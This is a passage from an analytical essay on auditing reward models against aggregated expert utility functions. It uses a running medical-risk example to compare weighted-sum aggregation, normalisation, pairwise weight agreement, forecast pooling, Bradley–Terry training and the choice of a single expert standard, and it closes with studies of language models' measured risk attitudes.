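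Weighted sums ignore how evenly utility is spread among a group's members, but this objection is weaker when the members are experts judging for someone else. Suppose one member cares only about length of life and another only about freedom from pain. Treatment 1 gives an even chance of a long life with pain or a short life without it. Treatment 2 gives an even chance of a long life without pain or a short life with it. Both members are indifferent between the treatments, so any weighted sum of their expected utilities is the same for both treatments. But under treatment 2 the members' utilities are always equal, while under treatment 1 one member always gets everything and the other nothing. Keeney notes that a group might prefer the fairer option in such cases. This is a serious reason to doubt the formula if the members are people who benefit or suffer. It has little force when they are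 physicians judging for a patient, because giving the patient an outcome that a physician ranks low isn't unfair to the physician. It regains some force if the physicians represent different groups of patients.

### Equal weights depend on the scale

Suppose an auditor gives A and B equal weights and compares 3.5 sure years with treatment R, the even chance of 10 years or 0. On the scale used so far, where 0 years has utility 0 and 10 years has utility 1, the expected utility of the sure years is 0.150 lower than that of R for A and 0.092 higher for B. These differences sum to −0.058, so the pooled function favours R.

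Now suppose the audit also includes outcomes of up to 40 years, the experts' curves continue in the same way, and 40 years has utility 1. A's utility is x/40, so the difference for A shrinks to a quarter of its size, −0.038. B's utility is (x/40)^0.5, so B's difference only halves, to +0.046. The sum is now positive, so the pooled function ranks the sure years higher, even though neither expert's preferences have changed. Equal weights on the 40-year scale are the same as weights of one-third for A and two-thirds for B on the 10-year scale.

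Range normalisation sets each expert's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Variance normalisation instead rescales each expert's utilities to have the same variance across the options. William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord defended it in 2020 as a way of giving different views an equal say. The following table applies both methods to A and B, with the variance calculated over every whole number of years up to a maximum. Each figure is the rescaled utility of 3.5 sure years minus that of R.

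| Longest life on the list | Range: A | Range: B | Range favours | Variance: A | Variance: B | Variance favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | −0.150 | +0.092 | R | −0.474 | +0.318 | R |
| 25 years | −0.060 | +0.058 | R | −0.200 | +0.225 | 3.5 sure years |
| 40 years | −0.038 | +0.046 | 3.5 sure years | −0.127 | +0.184 | 3.5 sure years |

The methods give different results in the middle row, and both methods' results change as the list grows. If an auditor recalculates the scale for each list of options, both methods violate Keeney's condition that removing an option should not affect the others. Fixing the scale before the audit avoids this, but someone still has to choose its endpoints. The heart-transplant study's averaged weights also depend on a scaling convention, because each participant's weights had to add up to 1.

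Nascimento points out that rescaling the members' utilities doesn't change which functions can be written as weighted sums of them. Normalisation is therefore a way of choosing the weights, and an auditor can avoid much of the argument about scales by reporting the result for all weights. On the 10-year scale, the pooled function favours the sure years whenever A's weight is below 38%, so a reward model that prefers R is wrong at those weights and right at higher ones.

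### Setting the weights by agreement in pairs

Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions with Multiple Criteria*, offer a way to obtain weights from the experts themselves. Two experts only have to agree on the utility of one outcome that they value differently. For 3.5 years, A's utility is 0.35 and B's is 0.59. Suppose that they settle on 0.45 as their joint view. Since the pair's utility is a weighted average of the two, A's weight is

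(0.592 − 0.45) / (0.592 − 0.35) = 0.59,

and B's is 0.41. These weights then fix the pair's utility for every other outcome.

If joint utilities must respect unanimity, one compromise settles all the others. Baucells and Sarin explain this with two people who value $0, $200, $500 and $1,000. The first person's utilities are 0, 0.20, 0.50 and 1, and the second's are 0, 0.40, 0.75 and 1. If they agree on a joint utility of 0.55 for $500, the first person has 80% of the weight, so their joint utility for $200 must be 0.24. Suppose they choose 0.32 instead, which is closer to the second person's 0.40. One gamble gives a 60% chance of $500, and another gives a 75% chance of $200 and a 12% chance of $1,000, with nothing otherwise in both cases. Both people prefer the first gamble, by 0.30 to 0.27 and by 0.45 to 0.42, but their joint utilities favour the second by 0.36 to 0.33, which violates unanimity.

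For larger groups, Baucells and Sarin extend unanimity to subgroups. If two separate subgroups both prefer X to Y, the combined group must prefer X too. A panel of n experts then needs only n − 1 agreements between pairs, provided these connect all the experts and no three of the experts' utility functions lie on one line. Suppose B and C, whose utilities for 3.5 years are 0.59 and 0.77, agree on 0.70. Together with the agreement between A and B, this gives weights of 36% for A, 25% for B and 39% for C. The panel's utility for 3.5 sure years is then 0.58, so the panel prefers them to R.

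The same two agreements imply a joint utility of 0.57 for A and C, although they have never discussed it. If A and C would have chosen 0.50, the panel's weights depend on which pairs the auditor brought together. Baucells and Sarin say it is an open empirical question whether the choice of pairs systematically affects the weights. They recommend showing the experts what their agreements imply and letting them revise. An auditor could also collect the redundant third agreement, between A and C, as a check, much like repeating a question.

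The method also works for trade-off weights. E and F, who give years weights of 0.8 and 0.5, might agree on 0.7. That is below the threshold of 0.75 in the earlier choice between 6 years mostly free of pain and 8 years mostly with pain, so the pair would prefer the shorter life. As with 3.5 years, the number they negotiate decides the disputed ranking almost directly. An expert who realises this can bargain for a ranking instead of reporting a view about the compromise. The method also assumes that every pair can reach an agreement. Physicians may give way to a senior colleague.

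Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021) prove in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* that, when the experts' views are varied enough, this subgroup rule also requires each expert to have a fixed weight relative to every other expert, whoever else is on the panel. An auditor therefore can't follow the rule and also give cardiologists and surgeons half the influence each regardless of their numbers, because each new cardiologist would reduce the weight of the existing cardiologists relative to the surgeons. If the rule protects only weak preferences, so that a subgroup's strict preference needn't carry over when the other subgroup is indifferent, it also allows a strict hierarchy in which the panel follows its highest-ranked members and ignores the rest.

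### When experts differ in both forecasts and utilities

Harsanyi's theorem no longer applies if the experts also assign different probabilities. In 1979, Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser studied procedures that derive a group's probabilities only from its members' probabilities, and its utilities only from their utilities. They proved that if such a procedure preserves agreement about probabilities and never overrides a unanimous preference, the group's probabilities must always be those of a single member. Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish found in 1989 that when two people differ in both probabilities and utilities, the only way to respect their shared preferences and obey expected utility theory is generally to adopt one person's view entirely. Philippe Mongin proved related results in 1995 for groups whose members' views are sufficiently diverse.

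For example, a patient will take a test for a harmless trait that affects neither R nor the alternative of 3.5 years for certain. Expert A thinks the test has a 30% chance of being positive, and expert B thinks 70%. The auditor adds their expected utilities with equal weights on the 10-year scale and asks which option the panel should choose after each result.

| Test result | A's contribution | B's contribution | Total | Panel prefers |
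|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 0.3 × (−0.150) = −0.045 | 0.7 × 0.092 = +0.064 | +0.019 | 3.5 sure years |
| Negative | 0.7 × (−0.150) = −0.105 | 0.3 × 0.092 = +0.027 | −0.078 | R |

The panel becomes cautious after a positive result and bold after a negative one, although the result is medically irrelevant, because the sum gives more weight to whoever predicted the result better. No single utility curve combined with a single set of probabilities would produce this pattern. Giving the better predictor more weight is sensible when pooling later forecasts, but B's luck in predicting a test for a harmless trait is no reason to adopt B's risk attitude.

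One response is to let the utility curve depend on the test result. Mongin observed in 1998 that a weighted sum then almost trivially satisfies the formal requirements. But choices alone then no longer determine which part of a preference is a forecast and which part is a value. *Shared Preferences and State-Dependent Utilities* proves that even when the two parts are identifiable, a compromise between two people exists only under very restrictive conditions.

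### Unanimity that rests on opposite beliefs

The impossibility results treat every unanimous preference as binding, and there are good reasons not to. In 2004, Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler gave the example of a duel. Two men both prefer fighting to calling the duel off, because each expects to win. Suppose each gives winning a utility of 1, losing −5 and no duel 0, and believes he has a 90% chance of winning. Each then expects a utility of 0.4 from the duel. But the duel is worth fighting only for a man whose chance of winning is above five-sixths, and both men's chances can't be that high, so their agreement depends on at least one of them being wrong.

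Physicians can agree in the same way. Suppose a drug gives a patient either 9 years with pain or 4 years without it. An untreated patient lives 7 years, with pain on half the days. E thinks the drug has an 80% chance of giving the longer life, and F thinks it has an 80% chance of giving the painless one.

| Expert | 9 years with pain | 4 years without pain | No drug | Drug, own forecast | Drug, if each result has a 50% chance |
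|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E (w = 0.8) | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| F (w = 0.5) | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.575 |

Experts E and F both recommend the drug, but E would do so only if the chance of the longer life is above 70%, and F only if it is below 40%. No shared forecast would therefore lead both to recommend it, and if the chance is between those figures, both would reject it. A reward model that ranks giving no treatment above giving the drug contradicts a unanimous panel but isn't necessarily wrong.

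Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler therefore proposed that a group should respect unanimity only when its members agree on the probabilities of the events that matter. Under some technical conditions, this implies that the group's utility is a weighted average of the members' utilities, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. The two sets of weights can differ, so a panel can give its best forecaster more influence over the probabilities without giving that person more influence over the utilities. If E and F get equal weights for both, the pooled utility is 0.60 for the drug and 0.63 for no treatment, so the pooled standard rejects a drug that both physicians recommend. This is a defect if a panel must always follow its members' advice, but here the advice rests on two forecasts that can't both be right.

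### Pooling the forecasts first

The other reply to the impossibility results is to pool the experts' forecasts into one, assign it to every expert, and then apply Harsanyi's theorem to their utility functions. This violates the requirement to respect unanimous preferences that rest on conflicting forecasts, but the duel example already gives a reason to drop that requirement.

Researchers also disagree about how to pool forecasts. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the probabilities. Geometric pooling multiplies them, each raised to the power of its weight, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. The difference can be large for rare events. If one physician puts the risk of a side effect at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, linear pooling with equal weights gives about 0.5%, while geometric pooling gives about 0.1%.

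Supporters of geometric pooling point out that it is commutative, meaning that it gives the same result whether the experts' forecasts are combined before or after the experts learn something new. Yang (2024), in *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation*, argues that this property is not always desirable. Suppose, for example, that Alice thinks there is a 90% chance of no disease outbreak and a 10% chance of a mild one, while Bob is certain of a severe one. When they learn that there is an outbreak of some kind, Alice becomes certain that it is mild, and Bob remains certain that it is severe. Someone who sees only these later opinions might give them equal weight, but someone who remembers the earlier ones would trust Alice less, because she considered an outbreak unlikely. Averaging the earlier forecasts with equal weights and then updating gives a mild outbreak a probability of 9%, compared with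 50% if the later forecasts are averaged.

Yang assumes that the experts supply only probabilities and that the person using them has a single utility function. He requires combining and updating to give the same result in either order, but only when the experts agreed beforehand on the probability of everything the new evidence rules out, so that the evidence reveals nothing about their skill. This requirement, together with two unanimity conditions and one of the standard axioms of expected utility, leads to linear pooling. Requiring that the order never matter, along with the unanimity conditions, would force the user to adopt one expert's forecasts. Without the expected utility axiom, other rules are possible, including a cautious one that judges each option by whichever of several sets of weights is least favourable to it.

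The example is a reason for auditors to record the experts' forecasts before showing them shared evidence. An auditor who records only the later forecasts cannot tell which experts predicted the evidence well.

### Approximate unanimity and reward models

Harsanyi's original theorem applies only when the group's utility respects unanimity exactly, which real panels and reward models rarely do. Nascimento proves a version for near misses. Suppose that whenever every member ranks X at least as high as Y, the group's utility for X is at most ε below its utility for Y. Then some weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights, is always within ε/2 of the group's utility. The converse also holds. For a finite set of outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the largest amount by which the group's utility violates unanimity.

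The theorem concerns a decision-maker who represents a group. An auditor can treat a reward model as that decision-maker if the model scores each gamble at the probability-weighted average of its scores for the outcomes. Suppose A and B are the whole panel, and the model scores 0, 3.5 and 10 years at 0, 0.20 and 1. A considers 3.5 sure years as good as a 35% chance of 10 years, and B considers them better. But the model scores the gamble at 0.35, which is 0.15 higher than the sure years. This is its largest violation, so the closest weighted sum of A's and B's utilities is 0.075 away from the model's scores, and no choice of weights could remove that part of the divergence.

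Another model might score 3.5 years at 0.45. It matches a pooled function that gives A 59% of the weight, so its distance from the nearest weighted sum is zero. It differs by 0.02 from the pooled function with equal weights only because the weights differ. Reporting the distance from the nearest weighted sum separately from the difference due to weights would show a developer how much of a divergence depends on a disputed choice of weights. The model's scores first need to be put on a fixed scale, since doubling them all would double ε.

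### Experts who each have several utility functions

Some experts may not have a single utility function to contribute. For example, every physician on a panel might consider both A's curve and B's curve reasonable, and therefore be unable to say whether R is better than 3.5 sure years. Any single pooled function would still rank one option above the other or rate them equal, even though no physician on the panel was willing to make such a judgment.

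The group can also keep a set of utility functions. Danan, Gajdos and Tallon showed that ordinary unanimity then requires each function in the group's set to be a weighted sum of functions from the members' sets. Kurata and Nakamura point out that this still lets the group discard most of the possibilities. For example, the panel could adopt A's curve alone, although every member also accepts B's. Under their principle for reserved judgements, described earlier, the group must keep any function that all the members accept, though its origin and unit may differ. If all the members have the same set and the group also respects ordinary unanimity, it must adopt exactly that set.

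Kurata and Nakamura also consider a much weaker principle, which requires only that the group not rank Y at least as high as X when every member prefers X to Y. Under mild conditions, this holds exactly when at least one function in the group's set is a weighted sum of some combination of the members' functions. An auditor who is unsure which principle to adopt could start with this one, since few people would reject it when the experts make the same forecasts. Whichever principle the panel adopts, a developer may still need to choose a single function for training.

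### Aggregation during training

Most developers collect comparisons from many annotators and fit one Bradley–Terry model to all of them, without ever choosing a pooled utility function. Micha (2025), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, explains that this approach treats disagreement as noise around a truth that everyone shares. If annotators have different values, training still combines their views, but according to a rule that nobody chose.

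Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell showed in 2023 that the learned scores rank options by Borda count if every pair of options appears equally often in the data. An option's Borda count is the chance that a randomly chosen annotator prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative, so it doesn't measure how strongly people prefer the option.

Suppose that six of ten annotators have A's utility function and four have C's, and that they all answer without error. If the data only compare R with 3.5 sure years, 60% of the answers favour R, so the reward model ranks R higher. But on the 10-year scale, each annotator with A's function prefers R by 0.15, while each one with C's prefers the sure years by 0.27. The average utility is 0.52 for the sure years and 0.50 for R. The equally weighted pooled function therefore ranks the sure years higher, contrary to the reward model,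 even though the model learned correctly from error-free labels.

The training data now also includes a third option, 3 sure years. Everyone prefers 3.5 years to 3, the six annotators like A prefer R to both, and the four like C prefer both to R.

| Option | Share preferring it to R | Share preferring it to 3.5 years | Share preferring it to 3 years | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
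| 3.5 sure years | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| 3 sure years | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The model now ranks 3.5 sure years above R because the sure years easily win comparisons with an option that nobody would choose. This ranking matches the pooled function only because of which comparisons the developer included. A different third option could have reversed it.

Micha compares Bradley–Terry training with two conditions from voting theory. Unanimity requires the model to score one option above another if everyone prefers it. The second condition requires the model to match the majority's view on every pair, if some reward function can do so. In the example, the majority ranks R first, 3.5 years second and 3 years third, so the model trained on three options violates the second condition. Micha reports that Bradley–Terry training can violate both conditions when the reward must be a linear function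 of the options' features. The linear restriction matters for unanimity because a model that can give each option any score ranks options by Borda count when the data compare all pairs equally often, and an option that everyone prefers to another has the higher Borda count.

Micha describes another rule that satisfies both conditions, based on how many majority contests each option wins. It would not bring the model closer to a pooled utility function in this example. A 60% majority prefers R to the sure years, but the average utility of the sure years is higher because the minority's preference is stronger. A developer has to decide whether strength of preference should count, and an auditor who uses a weighted sum as the standard is assuming that it should.

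To test whether a divergence comes from this difference in rules, the auditor can simulate the training. The auditor uses the elicited utility functions to predict how the annotators would have answered the training comparisons, fits a Bradley–Terry model to those answers, and compares the result with the real reward model. If the two models agree with each other but not with the pooled function, correcting individual labels won't help, and the developer would need to change how the training combines the labels. If the real model also differs from the simulated one, the aggregation rule can't explain the whole divergence. The simulation is informative only if the experts resemble the annotators, which the auditor can check by asking the experts to answer some of the original comparisons.

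## Choosing one utility function as the standard

An auditor who can't defend any weights for a weighted sum can give one person all the weight. The standard is then a utility function that someone holds, and it doesn't have to be put on a common scale with anyone else's. But the result may depend entirely on whose function the auditor chooses. The following table shows how six grounds for choosing a function apply to a reward model that prefers R, the even chance of 10 years or 0, to 3.5 years for certain.

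| Ground for choosing | Utility function chosen | Value of R | Is the model wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expert's competence | No clear choice among A, B and C | – | Unsettled |
| A mandate to maximise expected life years | A's | 5 years | No |
| The preferences of those who bear the outcome | The patient's | Varies | Depends on the patient |
| The median expert | B's | 2.5 years | Yes |
| The most cautious expert | C's | 0.625 years | Yes |
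| Agreement after discussion | Whatever the experts agree on | Unknown in advance | If they agree on less than 3.5 years |

### The expert's competence

When experts disagree about facts, it makes sense to trust those who have been right before. Roger Cooke's classical model, published in 1991, does this with questions whose answers the organiser knows and the experts don't. For each unknown quantity, an expert gives a low figure, a middle figure and a high figure. The true value should fall below the low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. If pᵢ are these four proportions and sᵢ are the proportions the expert achieves on N questions, the organiser computes

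2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. The organiser reads it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's weight is this score times a measure of how narrow their ranges are, and experts below a cutoff get no weight.

Suppose two physicians answer 20 questions about survival after surgery. The true values fall into the first physician's four ranges 1, 9, 9 and 1 times, which gives a perfect score of 1. They fall into the second physician's ranges 3, 7, 7 and 3 times, which gives a score of 0.10. If their ranges are equally narrow, the first physician gets ten times as much weight as the second.

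Nobody can write such questions about utilities, because an organiser can't look up how many sure years R is really worth. The auditor therefore can't score 5, 2.5 and 0.625 years by their distance from the truth, and can only check whether experts understand the questions, repeat their answers and avoid dominated options. These checks could exclude a physician who prefers "8 years or 0" to R, but A, B and C would all pass. Scoring experts on consistency would also tend to favour A's attitude without providing any reason to adopt it. Someone who multiplies years by probabilities gives the same answer every time, while someone who thinks about what an early death would mean for a patient may waver.

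One reply is that some experts know the outcomes better. John Stuart Mill argued that the best judges of two pleasures are people who have experienced both. Similarly, someone who has lived with and without daily pain, or has treated it for decades, may understand it better than someone who has to imagine it. This is a good but not decisive reason to give their trade-off weights more authority. People adapt to illness and may come to rate it as less bad than they once did, and it's debatable whether their earlier or later view should count.

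Experience helps less in choosing between risk attitudes. No one can compare both results of R from experience, because one of them is death, and patients who survived may consider the gamble wise only because it succeeded. Two people can also know exactly what ten more years would be like and still disagree about what chance of death is worth accepting to get them.

### An institution's mandate

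The auditor could instead adopt the rule of the body responsible for the decision, such as a health service or a regulator. The auditor writes the rule as a utility function and asks the body to confirm it. Many health bodies count quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), in which a year in poor health counts as less than one in good health. *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a survey by the philosopher Johanna Thoma, explains that analysts often measure health quality without reference to risk and then maximise the expected number of QALYs. This makes the standard risk-neutral, whatever the patients' attitudes to risk. When all the years are healthy, this standard is the same as A's utility function.

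In Thoma's example, one treatment is certain to shorten a patient's life by two years, and another has a 10% chance of shortening it by 18 years. An analyst who counts expected years prefers the second, because the average loss is 1.8 years. If the patient would otherwise live 20 years and the experts' curves continue beyond 10, A agrees with the analyst, but B and C prefer the certain loss.

A public body has a claim to set the standard that no individual physician has, because it answers to the people its rules affect, they can challenge those rules, and the same rules apply to everyone. But its authority may not extend to the question in the audit. Adopting expected QALYs to divide a budget among many patients doesn't give a health service the right to decide how much risk one patient should take in surgery. The objection is stronger if the institution is the developer, since it would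 be setting the standard for its own model.

### The people who bear the outcome

Physicians already try to respect patients' preferences about outcomes. Nicholas Makins argued in 2023 that medical decisions should also take account of patients' attitudes to risk, as Philosophy & Medicine's *Should doctors take more risks when treating risk seeking patients* explains. To follow this proposal, the auditor would ask patients the elicitation questions and ask physicians only for forecasts. Physicians' recommendations are a poor substitute for patients' answers. Thoma's survey cites a meta-analysis in which people's predictions of what others would choose were largely unrelated to the choices they made on others' behalf.

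Thoma identifies two main arguments for deferring to patients' risk attitudes. One is that a patient's risk attitude partly determines which gambles are in their interest. The other is that overriding it fails to respect their autonomy. Luc Bovens disagrees that deference is required. He argues that people may reasonably choose more cautiously for others than those others would for themselves, because the person choosing feels responsible if things go badly.

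Thoma argues that the case for deference depends on what a risk attitude is. Suppose a cautious patient values every year equally, a physician chooses R for them, and it succeeds. If the patient is cautious only as a way of pursuing more years, the physician has given them everything they wanted. But if they also value security for its own sake, they have lost some of that security even though the operation succeeded. The arguments for respecting preferences about outcomes extend easily to valuing security for its own sake, but it is doubtful that they extend to caution that is only a way of pursuing more years.

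The choices themselves may not reveal which kind a patient has. Buchak (2017), in *Taking Risks behind the Veil of Ignorance*, uses a theory that separates the value of outcomes from the weight people give to chances. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the chance of the better one, the value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)].

The risk function r gives the weight of a benefit that arrives with probability p. If a patient values every year equally and r(p) = p², R is worth 0.25 × 10 = 2.5 years to that patient, the same as to B. This patient and B would make identical choices among all gambles that give some number of years or nothing, so the auditor would need other questions to tell them apart.

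### The median expert

To find the median expert, the auditor ranks the experts by certainty equivalent and takes the middle one, B. If every expert prefers a standard closer to their own, a majority prefers the median to any alternative. The median is also less sensitive to exaggeration than the average. If C claimed that R was worthless, the median would stay at 2.5 years, while the average would fall from 2.7 to 2.5. Thoma's survey describes a related proposal by Scharding, who argued in 2021 that deferring to everyone's own risk attitude is unworkable, and that public risks are justifiable if someone with the population's average risk attitude would accept them.

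However, the fact that a utility function is in the middle isn't evidence that it is right. Buchak argues that following the majority is especially unsuitable for risk. If most people prefer chocolate ice cream, that may be a reason to buy chocolate for someone whose taste you don't know. But if most people would accept a certain risk and a sizeable minority would refuse it, the majority's view doesn't justify imposing that risk on someone whose attitude you don't know.

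There may also be no median expert. If experts differ in both risk attitude and trade-off weight, the expert with the median risk attitude may give pain an unusually high or low weight. Taking the median answer to each question would then combine the views of different people.

### The most cautious expert

Buchak's alternative is to choose for another person by their own risk attitude if you know it, and otherwise by the most risk-avoidant attitude within reason. In her example, an acquaintance has a painful shoulder, and the cause is equally likely to be a muscle spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would greatly relieve a spasm but make a pulled muscle intensely painful. Ice would do nothing for a spasm and mildly relieve a pulled muscle. You might reasonably choose heat for yourself, but Buchak thinks you should choose ice for someone whose attitude to risk you don't know.

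An auditor would apply Buchak's rule by excluding experts whose caution is unreasonable and choosing the most cautious of the rest. Her reason is that a bad result needs a stronger justification than a good one. If treating someone with heat leaves them in intense pain, it's a poor excuse to say that heat would have worked well if they'd had a spasm. She adds that even a good result needs some justification when another choice would have done better, so the default shouldn't be based only on the worst case.

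In a survey, Thoma objects that Buchak hasn't shown why people can complain about too much risk but not about too much caution. A patient who dies after 3.5 years could also ask why nobody offered them an even chance of ten. The problem is worse when the sure option offers fewer years. By C's standard, a model is wrong to prefer R to one sure year. But choosing R would lose C the equivalent of only 0.375 years, while choosing the sure year would lose A 4 years. Minimax regret, measured in years, would favour R.

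Caution may also be the wrong default for people with only bad options. Hecht (2021), in *Permissible Risk-Inclination in Other-regarding Choices*, argues that it is sometimes permissible to choose a riskier option for someone else even if it doesn't maximise expected utility. According to Thoma's survey, Hecht means gambles that might lift a person above the threshold of a minimally decent life. Suppose a patient can have three months in hospital or a 2% chance of ten healthy years. The gamble averages 0.2 years, which is less than three months, so A, B and C would all reject it, but Hecht's argument might still permit it.

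The auditor also has to decide what counts as reasonable. Buchak accepts that nobody can draw this line precisely, but if the auditor considers C unreasonable, B's utility function becomes the standard and the value of R quadruples. Adding physicians to the panel can make the standard more cautious but never less, because the standard comes from the most cautious reasonable member. The default is also only for patients whose attitudes are unknown, so it hardly applies to an AI system that can ask them.

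### Agreement after discussion

Experts could also answer privately, exchange reasons and answer again until they agree. The Delphi method does this in anonymous rounds, which makes it harder for senior members to pressure others. Discussion can expose misunderstandings and raise considerations some experts had missed. If all the experts then accept the same utility function for reasons they can state, it is better justified as the standard than one chosen by a formula.

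But discussion can also change people's views for reasons unrelated to the merits. In 1961, James Stoner reported that groups discussing imaginary dilemmas recommended more risk than their members had recommended on average beforehand. Later experiments found shifts towards caution on other dilemmas. The auditor can check whether an agreement has lasted by asking the experts again, in private, some weeks later. If A accepted a value of 3 years for R in the discussion but has returned to 5, the agreement no longer represents A's view. The experts may also fail to agree, so the auditor needs a fallback rule.

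### Whether the model acts for each patient or for the developer

A reward model can influence advice to thousands of patients, while a physician advises one at a time. Thoma argues in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents* that the right risk attitude for an artificial agent depends on whether it represents the individual user or whoever would otherwise have made each decision, or instead represents the designers and regulators who control many decisions at once.

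Thoma imagines an automated rescue centre that can send a team to one of two accidents. At the first, the team is sure to save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many people would choose the first, and Thoma considers this neither irrational nor immoral, even though the second saves more people on average. But if a designer has to settle 100 independent cases in the same way, always choosing the first accident saves 100 people, while always choosing the second saves 150 on average, with less than a 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. Thoma concludes that it is unreasonable for the designer to be cautious in each case.

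Thoma doesn't claim that designers should always be risk-neutral. Reasonable people can disagree about risk, so if an AI system stands in for its users, letting them set its risk attitude avoids imposing one view on them. It also seems unfair to hold users responsible for choices that make sense only across thousands of cases. But a designer who follows cautious users will almost certainly get a worse total outcome. Thoma thinks that either answer has serious drawbacks and that designers have to choose, because the two perspectives recommend different actions.

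*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) draws a similar distinction between proxy agents, which should copy their users' risk attitudes, and off-the-shelf tools, whose attitudes developers should set or tightly limit. In the paper's example, two people both value a popular restaurant more than twice as much as a mediocre one, and both expect a 50% chance of getting a table at the popular one. One takes the chance and the other books the mediocre restaurant. An assistant given only their tastes and the probabilities couldn't choose correctly for both.

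An auditor would test the two models differently. For a proxy, the auditor could state in the prompt that the patient shares A's attitude, then C's, and check that the value of R falls from about 5 years to about 0.6 years. For a tool, the auditor would check that the value stays within the developer's limits for any prompt. Clatterbuck and colleagues warn that an AI agent matched to a reckless user may endanger other people, so a proxy may also need limits.

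### Repeating the gamble

Thoma's argument seems to favour A over C. Suppose 100 patients each choose between R and 3.5 sure years, and their operations succeed or fail independently. If all choose R, their expected total is 500 years, compared with 350 if all choose the sure option. If C counts all patients' years equally and is cautious only out of dislike for uncertainty, then C applies the curve (x/10)^0.25 to the average number of years per patient.

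| Patients | Chance that R gives fewer total years | Value of R per patient, A | Value of R per patient, C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5 years | 0.625 years |
| 4 | 31% | 5 years | 3.8 years |
| 10 | 17% | 5 years | 4.8 years |
| 100 | 0.09% | 5 years | 4.98 years |

With four patients, C already prefers R. But C may instead be cautious because C thinks the first years of a life are worth more than later ones. C would then value each patient's life separately and add up the utilities. With 100 patients, the sure years have a total utility of 77 and R has an expected total of 50, so C still prefers the sure years. Adding patients doesn't change this preference, because one patient's tenth year doesn't compensate another for an immediate death.

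An auditor can explore C's reasons by removing the uncertainty about the total and asking whether 100 patients should live 3.5 years each, or 50 should live 10 years and 50 die immediately. If C only dislikes uncertainty, C will choose the second option. Choosing the first suggests that C values early years more than later ones or wants to protect the worst-off patients.

Buchak's theory supports that kind of protection. She argues that people should weigh the interests of the worse-off in the same way as they weigh bad possibilities when choosing for a stranger. If that weight is p², a population in which half live 10 years and half die is worth 2.5 years per person, so giving everyone 3.5 years is better, however many patients there are. Buchak (2026) again argues for a close connection between taking risks for one person and distributing benefits across people, in the abstract of a July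 talk. Thoma largely sets aside how risks are distributed, so the two philosophers disagree more about whether a better total is enough than about the arithmetic.

The arithmetic also assumes that patients' outcomes are independent. Suppose the 50% chance of success reflects uncertainty about whether the true rate is 30% or 70%. This changes nothing for a single patient, but the chance that R gives 100 patients fewer total years than the sure option rises from 0.09% to about 42%. A reward model that overestimates an operation will do so for every patient, so repeating the choice doesn't protect against the error.

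### Risk attitudes measured in language models

Developers may be choosing a risk attitude without noticing. Mikaelson and colleagues asked nine language models to choose between a 50-50 gamble averaging ten tokens and various sure amounts. The tokens would go to the model itself, a human or another AI system, and in the last two cases the model estimated what the recipient would prefer. The following table gives certainty equivalents for six of the nine models. A value of about 9.5 counts as risk-neutral because the sure amounts were whole numbers, and a model that switches to the sure amount between 9 and 10 gets the midpoint.

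| Model | Tokens for itself | Tokens for a human |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI) | 9.60 | 7.76 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 9.10 | 7.98 |
| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu AI) | 9.50 | 8.34 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 9.50 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 10.44 | 9.58 |

These attitudes may not carry over to years of life. If they did, even Kimi K3 would value R at 3.9 years for a human and prefer it to a guaranteed 3.5 years, contrary to B and C. But a model's risk aversion can grow with the stakes, so an auditor can't infer its attitude to surgery from small bets. When Mikaelson and colleagues used dollars and raised the average payoff from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's risk premium grew from 10% to 24% of that average, and GPT-5.6 Sol's grew from zero to about 8%.

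Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, compared the decisions of six models and 100 people in three tasks, which involved flying a drone, prioritising patients and investing money. Participants first reported how risky a situation seemed, then chose one of five levels of caution. Sun and colleagues tried to separate caution from beliefs about danger by analysing how reported risk led to choices. Five of the models kept the same order of boldness across all three tasks. The sixth, Grok 4, was the boldest with the drone and the most cautious on the other two.

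Sun and colleagues report perfect agreement between the rankings (p = 0.017), but only after leaving out Grok 4. With all six models, the drone ranking has a correlation of 0.33 with each of the others (p = 0.469). Dropping the one model that didn't fit the pattern makes the evidence for a general risk attitude look stronger than it is. The results still suggest that some models have fairly stable attitudes.

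A stable attitude isn't thereby a justified one. C is as stable as A in the running example, and a model that always valued R at zero would be perfectly stable. The cause of the stability matters too. Mikaelson and colleagues suspect that newer models are steadier because they simply calculate the average payoff. Among the answers from OpenAI's models that followed this average, the share that ignored the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. Claude Opus 5 paid more attention to context but was less steady. Its certainty equivalent for the same prompt had a standard deviation of 0.31 tokens, compared with at most 0.034 for three other frontier models. (The paper calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but these figures show the opposite.)

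A model that calculates averages will reach the same conclusion about R as A. That is no evidence for A's attitude, because averaging gives the tenth year the same weight as the first and ignores uncertainty, and the experts disagree about both of those choices. Stability makes a model's attitude easier to measure and predict, but the developer still needs a reason to want that attitude.

### Choosing the standard after seeing the results

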